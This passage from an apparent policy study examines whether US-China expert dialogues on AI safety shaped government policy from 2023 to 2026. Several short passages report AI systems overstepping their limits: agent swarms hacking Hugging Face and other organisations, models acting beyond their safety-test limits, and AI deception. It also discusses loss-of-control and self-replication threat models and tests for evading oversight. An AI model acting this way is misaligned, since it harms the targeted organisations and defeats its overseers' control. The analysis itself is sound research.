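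Other informed observers support parts of the ranking. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* judged that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to persuade Chinese regulators, whose main concern is political content. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists might do better. The nuclear result is less certain. Before the 2024 Geneva talks, Xiao and Zhu predicted in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that consensus would be easier to reach on social questions than on military security. The former officials may have rated nuclear risk highly only because they had seen an agreement on it.

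James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, shared the former officials' caution. In October 2026 he said that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), though the Americans who met in Thailand would probably object to the principles.

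### Advice to organisers and possible harms

The fullest advice on running an AI safety dialogue is the 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation. They drew on handbooks for track two dialogues, their own knowledge of AI governance and three earlier sets of meetings, including Pugwash and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. They acknowledged having little experience of AI safety dialogues. Nobody has compared dialogues that follow the guide with ones that don't.

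Like Kelman's rules, the guide calls for joint analysis instead of bargaining and for confidentiality about who said what. It also recommends that a smaller group take over a question if the whole group gets stuck. It suggests meeting in a neutral country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and taking money from foundations without a political leaning. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism.

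Guest and colleagues also describe ways in which a dialogue could do harm, and a remedy for each.

Dialogues on AI safety risk spreading technical know-how, because safety and capability are hard to separate. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Organisers can forbid technical details, invite people who will respect the rule and keep to general concepts. They can also leave out researchers who build the most advanced systems, but those researchers are the best placed to change a company's practices. Guest and colleagues thought the danger was easy to exaggerate, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it, and Americans and Chinese are likely to be careful with each other anyway.

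A participant may also reveal how capable a country's systems are without explaining how to build them. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give the example of someone mentioning which research areas a company is investing in. If a rival learned that the AI systems running a country's infrastructure were fragile, it would know what to attack. Guest and Williams were unsure whether such disclosures would also intensify a race. In one formal model they cite, disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in another it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The paper lists safer topics, including red lines, outside audits and tests of whether a model could evade oversight, all of which IDAIS has discussed.

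Participants may be discredited at home, because some people will regard any meeting with a rival as disloyal. Organisers can reply that rivals have often cooperated against shared dangers, and can keep some or all of the participants' names from the public. They can also invite people with hawkish as well as friendly views of the other country. This would also help the scientists, because former negotiators like those Kimmel polled could tell them which of their proposals a government would reject.

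Adding people from other countries might make a meeting look less like a private arrangement between Americans and Chinese. But most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so the meeting could seem tilted against China.

Participants in these dialogues risk seeming to conduct unauthorised diplomacy. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to make clear that participants represent only themselves, and to keep the discussion on AI rather than wider relations between the countries. The Americans who went to Thailand took a different precaution and told the Pentagon what they planned to do, which makes it hard to accuse them of going behind the government's back. But telling the Pentagon may also lead the Chinese side to treat them as messengers, and so to speak less freely.

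To avoid making participants keener on powerful AI, the guide advises concentrating on safety and not dwelling on military uses, because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose. Yet the Brookings-Tsinghua and Thailand groups chose military uses as their main subject, and their members report that it went fairly well. They discussed accidents, which neither side wants. The retired officers taking part already knew that AI has military value, so the advice may suit computer scientists better.

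### How far to believe the participants

Participants are good witnesses to what happened at a meeting and whom they briefed afterwards. Only they could have described the exchange about the 75 per cent safety level or revealed that Pentagon officials met the Thailand team. They know much less about why a government later acted as it did.

An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting made the boldest claim, that without track-two dialogues AI probably would not have been one of the seven results of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi. He thought officials needed to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. The timing fits, and former officials could have passed the idea on. But AI is a very general topic for a summit, and the governments had other reasons to choose it by then, since ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and both had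 just attended Britain's AI Safety Summit.

Some participants make smaller claims than others about the same event. Kahl told the webinar that participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the two presidents had since endorsed it. He did not say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Forrest, whose foundation paid for the meetings, said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary", which had been out for only three months.

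Nearly everyone who describes these dialogues has some reason to praise them. Organisers need money, and former officials gain standing if people believe governments still listen to them. Chinese participants probably also need their institutions' approval to attend, which may be why their public remarks contain no criticism of Beijing. Admissions that work against these interests deserve more weight. Xiao, speaking at an event that the dialogue's funder had opened, said progress had been limited. Shanahan said the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions.

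The officials these dialogues are meant to influence would be better witnesses to their effect. Hass and Edelman have both worked in government, and Hass said he met scepticism about track two there. Edelman replied that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders to explore ideas for them. This plausibly explains why an official might use such work, but Edelman did not name a decision it had changed.

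## Chinese official documents compared with the experts' statements

If the scientists' dialogues have influenced the Chinese government, some of their ideas should appear in official documents written afterwards. Chinese leaders and regulators have written more about losing control of AI since the dialogues began. But most of the wording these documents share with the scientists' statements is too general to trace to a particular source, and the closest match is with the words of a Chinese adviser who had briefed the leadership in China.

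### Where the two countries stood in early 2024

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024. This was only a month after the Beijing meeting, so the results show roughly what worried the two countries before the dialogues could have had much effect. Thirty of the documents were Chinese, including regulations, party documents, technical standards and company white papers. The researchers read everything in the original language and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy they concerned. For each topic, two researchers separately rated agreement between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, then settled their differences by discussion.

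One paper comparing Chinese and American documents found strong agreement on only two risks: AI that works unreliably, and AI whose users can't tell how it reaches its results. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, was moderate. Some Chinese documents showed concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but American ones discussed this far more. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI-designed chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 version of a safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

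Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and the paper thanks one of the forum's founders for comments. The forum has an interest in finding common ground, so the paper's finding of little agreement about loss of control is more credible than a finding of broad agreement would have been. The choice of documents may be a bigger problem. The team found some of the Chinese ones through a Concordia AI report on AI safety, which would favor documents that mention safety, and 13 of the 30 came from companies. The American half of the comparison is also out of date, because it relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since rescinded.

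### Official texts of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Siddiqui and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a new institution or more work for existing ones. The scientists could have influenced the resolution, given its date, but oversight was among the least distinctive of their requests, and Chinese regulators had issued rules for generative AI a year earlier.

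On 9 September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published a much more detailed text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The scientists in Beijing had put replication and power seeking at the top of their list of red lines six months earlier, so this match is more specific. But American companies had been testing their models for such behaviour since 2023, and the drafters could have read about those tests. The Venice statement cannot have been a source, because the scientists were meeting in Venice that same month.

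The committee's stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October 2023. The initiative called for AI to remain under human control at all times, a phrase Xi used again in 2026. The phrase did not come from the dialogues, because IDAIS published its first statement later in October 2023.

In January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Ditchley Park group had also wanted governments to rein in "reckless competition". But any country facing export controls on chips has reason to want less competition.

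China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the morning after Andrew Yao and others presented the fourth IDAIS statement in the same city. A 13-point diplomatic text must have been ready well before then, but it could have drawn on the Venice statement of the previous autumn, since both propose emergency response, sharing of information about threats and better testing. In the translation by Geopolitechs (2025), a website on Chinese technology policy, the plan includes measures to "prevent misuse and abuse" but does not mention loss of control or red lines. It calls for investment in safety research without naming a figure, whereas the scientists had once asked for a third of research spending to go to safety. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) adds that the conference issued the plan, not the central government directly, and that nobody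 had identified a government body to carry it out.

TC260 revised its framework that September. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They stressed that the framework is not binding, but thought it might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. The revision came out seven weeks after the Shanghai statement, so the committee had little time to take in anything new from it, though three earlier statements were available to the drafters.

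### Xi's speech and the 2026 framework

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech there, he urged countries to "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable" and to "prevent abuses and malicious use" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Near the end, he called on them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

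By then the IDAIS scientists had been warning about loss of control for almost three years, so the timing is consistent with their influence. But the phrase could also have entered Chinese policy through the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The declaration acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explained the speech differently. She wrote that Chinese officials had treated the safety of the most powerful models as a remote problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as the gap closed.

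The conference chair's statement contains a closer parallel. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the chair stressed cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminals. The London signatories had made this their main subject three months before. However, China's diplomats could easily have taken up the subject because Washington had raised it. The US Treasury Secretary said in May that the planned talks with China would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026).

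Xi departed from the London group's position on one important point. The group was especially worried about powerful models that anyone can download. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) noted speculation that safety fears might lead regulators to stop such releases, but Xi instead reaffirmed China's commitment to open source.

On 14 September 2026, the regulators released TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface begins with a long sentence taken word for word from Xi's speech. The framework also adopts his phrase about risk awareness and secure, controllable AI as its guiding principle, according to the announcement in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Xi's words reached a technical document in less than two months, which is what one would expect if Evangelista's account of centralised states applies to China. No comparable borrowing from an IDAIS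 statement is known.

The drafters made "preventing loss of control" part of one of their five principles. They also wrote in the preface that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones. They wanted people to be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction would exceed human foresight and control (超出人类的预判和掌控).

### Advisers at home and abroad

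That last passage from the 2026 framework makes the same argument, in nearly the same words, as a speech by Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng said that AI was becoming able to improve itself, and that once it was in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", in Concordia AI's translation.

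Zheng also briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. The official summary of that session does not include what he said, but it records Xi's request for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list Xi repeated in July 2026. Zheng is therefore an identifiable person who had a specific idea and direct access to the leadership. No one has shown as much for an IDAIS statement.

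The scientists could have given Zheng the idea that self-improving machines might escape control, since the first red line in the Beijing statement covers AI that improves itself without human approval. He hadn't spoken publicly about the dangers of the most advanced AI before July 2025, so something may have changed his mind. But the idea dates from the 1960s, and a computer scientist of his standing could easily have come across it outside the dialogues.

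Some signatories of the IDAIS statements were advising the Chinese government long before the dialogues. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance since 2019. That year the committee published eight principles, one of which was that AI should be 安全可控, a phrase that also appears in Xi's speech and is officially translated there as "secure and controllable". If Xue now tells officials that AI must stay controllable, he is repeating advice he gave four years before the first meeting. The meetings might have given him newer evidence, such as the cases of AI deception in the Shanghai statement, or a better sense of what Western scientists would support. No published memo or briefing shows whether he passed any of this on.

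The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025, is another domestic channel. Five months earlier, the Venice group had asked each country to set up an AI safety authority. But Britain and the United States already had AI safety institutes by then, and China would have wanted an equivalent body if only to be represented at international meetings.

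The association's main achievement at the 2025 World AI Conference was a revised set of voluntary commitments for Chinese companies. The revision added a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. The companies also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but did not define those risks.

State-backed laboratories have gone further than ministries in adopting ideas like the scientists'. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had just co-hosted the IDAIS meeting, published a framework for managing severe risks, with Concordia AI as co-author. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory tested 18 models against them. The framework covers most of the Beijing list and uses the Venice idea of early-warning thresholds. Concordia AI, whose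 chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, links the dialogues to the framework.

The laboratory's director had already proposed red lines and yellow warning lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the one in Venice. Leading American companies had published similar frameworks by then. The dialogues could plausibly have influenced the laboratory's framework, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any government text. The framework does not bind government ministries, but an official from China's planning agency cited the laboratory's approach as a leading domestic example.

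CAICT, the state-linked academy with two signatories in Shanghai, may have changed as well. In 2024 its safety tests for AI models covered hazardous chemicals only as a kind of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT had significantly expanded the tests by early 2026 to include frontier risks. The head of CAICT had publicly warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction in July 2025, the same month his staff signed, so the institution was probably already moving in this direction.

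In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked foreign policy think tank, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report on how fast AI was advancing. Ideas from international science therefore reach people who advise the Chinese government, although the source in this case was not an IDAIS statement.

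Not all Chinese experts agree with the scientists who sign the statements. Another state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Many of the academic discussions had little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xiao, who has taken part in unofficial talks since 2019, wrote of an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments make the decisions. She wanted more systematic channels between them, which suggests the existing ones don't work very well.

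### What "secure and controllable" means

Sceptics can object that the official documents and the experts' statements use the same words for different aims. 可控 ("controllable"), like 安全 ("safety" or "security"), has several meanings. Arcesati noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese official who sincerely wants "controllable" AI could therefore mean a chatbot that runs on Chinese chips and does not criticise the party.

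Some passages that seem to express concern about losing control of AI can be explained by other concerns. A 2025 essay on national security, discussed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, warns that AI could reshape civilisation, global power structures and "social governance models", and calls for technology that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI thought this suggested concern about loss of control. But a threat to social governance models is at least partly a threat to the Communist Party's way of governing, and someone could have written the passage without knowing about runaway AI.

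Xi's speech is harder to interpret. He said that AI must always be under *human* control, which has nothing to do with whether the technology is Chinese or foreign. He also distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati saw as a possible sign that he was worried about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech gave human control a broader meaning, which included preserving human judgment and power. The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, can also describe a situation that has got out of hand. Xi used it in a sentence about regulators keeping up with a fast-moving technology, so he may have meant that society could lose control of AI's effects.

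In the same paragraph as his call for secure AI, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Two months earlier, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Both recognise the concern about AI but do not accept American restrictions in the name of safety.

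The preface to the 2026 framework is the clearest evidence against the sceptics. It describes a danger from AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can foresee, without mentioning foreign spies or political dissent. At least some Chinese policy drafters therefore use "loss of control" much as the scientists do. The framework also states, a page later, that promoting AI innovation is the first priority.

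### Few rules to match the wording

Apart from its agreements with Washington, the Chinese government has clearly adopted official wording on loss of control and misuse. Whether the dialogues contributed to this remains unproved. There is much less evidence that the government's conduct has changed, because its binding rules mostly deal with other problems.

A 2026 regulation bans companies from offering minors virtual romantic partners and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI companions, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security also concern current harms, and that legislators were in no hurry to pass a general AI law. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* found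 no new legal requirements in it.

Testing is also still incomplete. After the release of the 2026 framework, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed regular expert testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. The scientists had wanted independent audits of the most advanced developers since 2023.

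The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 may come closest to a binding rule on powerful AI. They would cover 23 technologies, including some involving models and agents, and AsiaOne reported that one of the ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, exporters must already register in advance, although the list is still a draft. But the controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, including models that anyone can misuse. In July, when such controls were only rumoured, Arcesati asked whether they reflected fear of what AI might do or fear of losing valuable know-how to foreigners. The exemption is easier to explain if the main fear was losing know-how, because export controls cannot protect know-how that is already public.

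Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the renewed Chinese commitments, and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the promises it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Compliance was also uneven among companies elsewhere.

A year later, *AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2026) carried more encouraging headlines. In September and October, they mentioned a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on the Kimi model's use for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. Executives of ByteDance and of Zhipu, which makes GLM, have signed IDAIS statements, so a dialogue could have influenced these companies directly rather than through a ministry. But the companies could also have taken these steps without the dialogues. OpenAI was releasing models in stages as early as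 2019, and a company has its own reasons to be careful with a model that can break into networks.

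## American policy and the government talks with China, 2024 to 2026

American officials have said more in public than Chinese officials about why the two governments began to talk about AI. Their accounts and the dates of events suggest that unofficial dialogue may have helped a little with the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreements are easier to explain by what new AI systems had done in the preceding months.

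### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The first official talks, held in Geneva, resulted from a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The IDAIS scientists met in Beijing four months later, too late to have prompted the talks, but their briefing could have influenced what the Chinese delegation said in Geneva.

The two delegations apparently expected different conversations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American side differently, saying that diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks and that technical expertise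 was "sorely lacking". Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who headed the American delegation, both worked on technology policy, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as technical expertise.

Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese used similar words, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But each side also published a complaint. The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore. Singer adds that Washington rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises about AI safety.

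By then the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, and Brookings had promised that they would support both governments. If the teams told their governments what the other side wanted to discuss, it did not produce a common agenda. That may not have been the experts' fault. The Chinese foreign ministry may have understood what the Americans wanted and preferred to talk about chips, in which case better communication would not have helped.

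Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still thought the meeting was worthwhile. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

### Who first proposed human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle by April 2024 and were proud that the two leaders endorsed it.

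The United States had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. Just before the Woodside summit, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Biden and Xi would promise to ban AI from controlling nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts doubted either country would accept a binding ban. According to RSIS, a State Department official publicly urged China in May 2024 to match the American commitment. Asia Financial reported that Washington was also asking for better crisis communications and for warnings before missile tests. Sullivan says the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have been working on it by the autumn of 2023.

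Brookings says that its dialogue can explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. But on this issue, the American government had a position well before the teams are known to have had one. The dialogue may even have got the idea from the government, because Colin Kahl, who led the American team, was a senior Pentagon official in 2022.

Track two more plausibly influenced the Chinese side. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Agreeing would also separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Chinese experts who had examined the idea with Americans could have told their government that it was not a trap. The group that met in Thailand was another possible route, since its members also discussed AI in nuclear command, according to DefenseScoop.

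No Chinese official is known to have confirmed any of this, and Sullivan does not credit track two with the statement. He calls unofficial talks valuable but thinks there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. He is probably the best American witness, but because he spent a year negotiating the statement, he is likely to remember his own work better than that of the professors in the unofficial talks.

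People also disagree about the agreement's value. Sullivan told reporters on the day that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that each country would have kept humans in control anyway, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the agreement is closer to an official statement than to a commitment. It still gave Washington some new information, because China accepted minor diplomatic friction with Russia. It did not ease the dispute over chips, and Xi attacked American export controls at the same meeting.

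### The change of administration in 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. According to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it continued after the transition. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its action plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, citing their "geostrategic value". In Shanghai that month, the IDAIS scientists warned that some existing AI systems had the ability and the tendency to undermine human control.

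The experts' concern had therefore stayed the same or grown while American policy moved away from it. This is the clearest evidence on the American side that agreement among scientists is not enough to change a government's policy. Elections can also break the personal connections that track two depends on. Former Biden officials such as Kahl presumably had fewer old colleagues to call in a Republican administration, whereas Xue Lan of Tsinghua has chaired the same Chinese expert committee since 2019.

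Proposals for official talks were available throughout this period. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published in April 2025, recommended official talks on military AI and a summit with AI at the top of the agenda. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit more than a year later, but by then an American company had given them both a new reason to do so.

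### Mythos and the agreement in Beijing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which helps selected organisations protect their systems. The project included no Chinese institutions. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

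Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for talks on 19 May. The White House said less about the talks. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and Asia Society found that Washington had issued no statement to match Beijing's announcement.

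The IDAIS scientists had met in London between Anthropic's announcement and the summit. They too were worried about non-state actors and wanted the United States and China to coordinate. Their statement came early enough to have prompted the agreement, but Mythos could have prompted both.

The evidence favours Mythos as the explanation for the effort to restart official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of the model the turning point in that effort. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the model's release heightened concern at high levels in both countries. Bessent had his own reason for alarm because, as Treasury Secretary, he looks after the financial system. According to Singer, he had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

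The London statement looks partly like a response to Mythos. The signatories asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, and Anthropic had just set up a similar project. Other proposals, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders and a legal compact on testing, had less to do with Mythos. Bessent and the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned neither of these in their brief descriptions of the talks in May, so those descriptions offer no evidence that either proposal influenced the governments.

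More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons, and they also reacted to the news about Mythos. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of the meeting with Mythos. A conference of that size takes time to arrange, so the organisers must have planned it before the announcement. Similarly, Mythos probably did not cause the London meeting but helped to determine what the participants discussed.

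Even if Mythos was the common cause, scientists could have helped officials understand it. In Haas's theory, a shock leads governments to seek expert advice. But American officials probably got their advice from companies and the government's own agencies. Asia Society reports that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety scientists, even at international meetings that both attended.

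The dialogues may have made more difference in China. Singer thought talks had better prospects in 2026 than in 2024 because China had begun to invest in AI safety. He pointed to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had tested models for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered its results similar to his company's. The laboratory had also co-hosted an IDAIS meeting and published red lines much like the scientists' own. China therefore had people who could discuss Mythos in technical detail when it alarmed the two governments, and the dialogues may have helped bring this about.

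American policy also changed after Mythos. An executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies could test them in secret. Ten days later the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable from the public.

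The London group had wanted governments to test models and delay their release where necessary, so American policy had moved in its direction. But the order mainly concerned hacking, and the signatories had been nearly as worried about biological weapons. They had also wanted legal obligations, whereas the American scheme was voluntary. Asia Society traces the order to the government's cyber and intelligence agencies. The order looks like a response to Mythos, since a response to the London statement would probably have included biology.

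### The September talks and the incident channel

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before he met the Chinese delegation, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in the assurance game who expects the other side to race would reason the same way. Chinese and Western scientists had by then signed five joint statements meant partly to weaken that expectation, but Bessent did not sound reassured. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests a more hopeful reading, in which Chinese cooperation could change his mind. He may also have been using China as an excuse to reject a policy he already disliked.

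On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese government published nearly the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government said what counts as an incident or whether a country has to report one.

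Many people had made similar suggestions, so the proposal cannot be traced to a single source by its content. Since their Venice meeting in 2024, the IDAIS scientists had wanted national authorities to report incidents to each other. In May 2026 a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese half of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents. The Center for American Progress recommended an "AI red phone" shortly before the New York talks.

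Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for incident reporting at the UN Security Council on 23 September, three days after Bessent made his proposal. So their speeches cannot have been its source, although either company could have raised the idea with him privately.

The channel overlaps only partly with the information sharing that the London signatories wanted. They were trying to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, which requires governments to exchange warnings and methods before an attack, whereas an incident channel is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. The channel could also cover an AI system that escapes from its developer, a danger the London text hardly mentions. In November, Bessent came closer to what the signatories wanted when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But MacCarthy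 and Schonander had recommended the same thing in July without citing the scientists.

The summer's accidents are a more likely cause of the channel than any of the statements. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like. She thought the best way to influence China was for Americans to show honestly what they were seeing.

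Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, welcomed the channel in remarks quoted in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He said that it did not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it was an acknowledgement that both were vulnerable. He would have had an interest in crediting track two dialogues with the idea, but he did not do so in those remarks.

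The journalist Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that when Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control", he closely echoed what Yoshua Bengio and others had told the Security Council the day before. But Xi had already been using the idea for three years, since before the first IDAIS statement, so the similarity is not strong evidence that the scientists influenced him.

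### The Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The event's host, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, runs its own track-two dialogue on the digital economy. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kevin Rudd had understood that the channel was already running, but Bessent's wording leaves this in doubt.

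Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. On the same day, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, since a president can reject rules written by the United Nations and still make a private arrangement with China.

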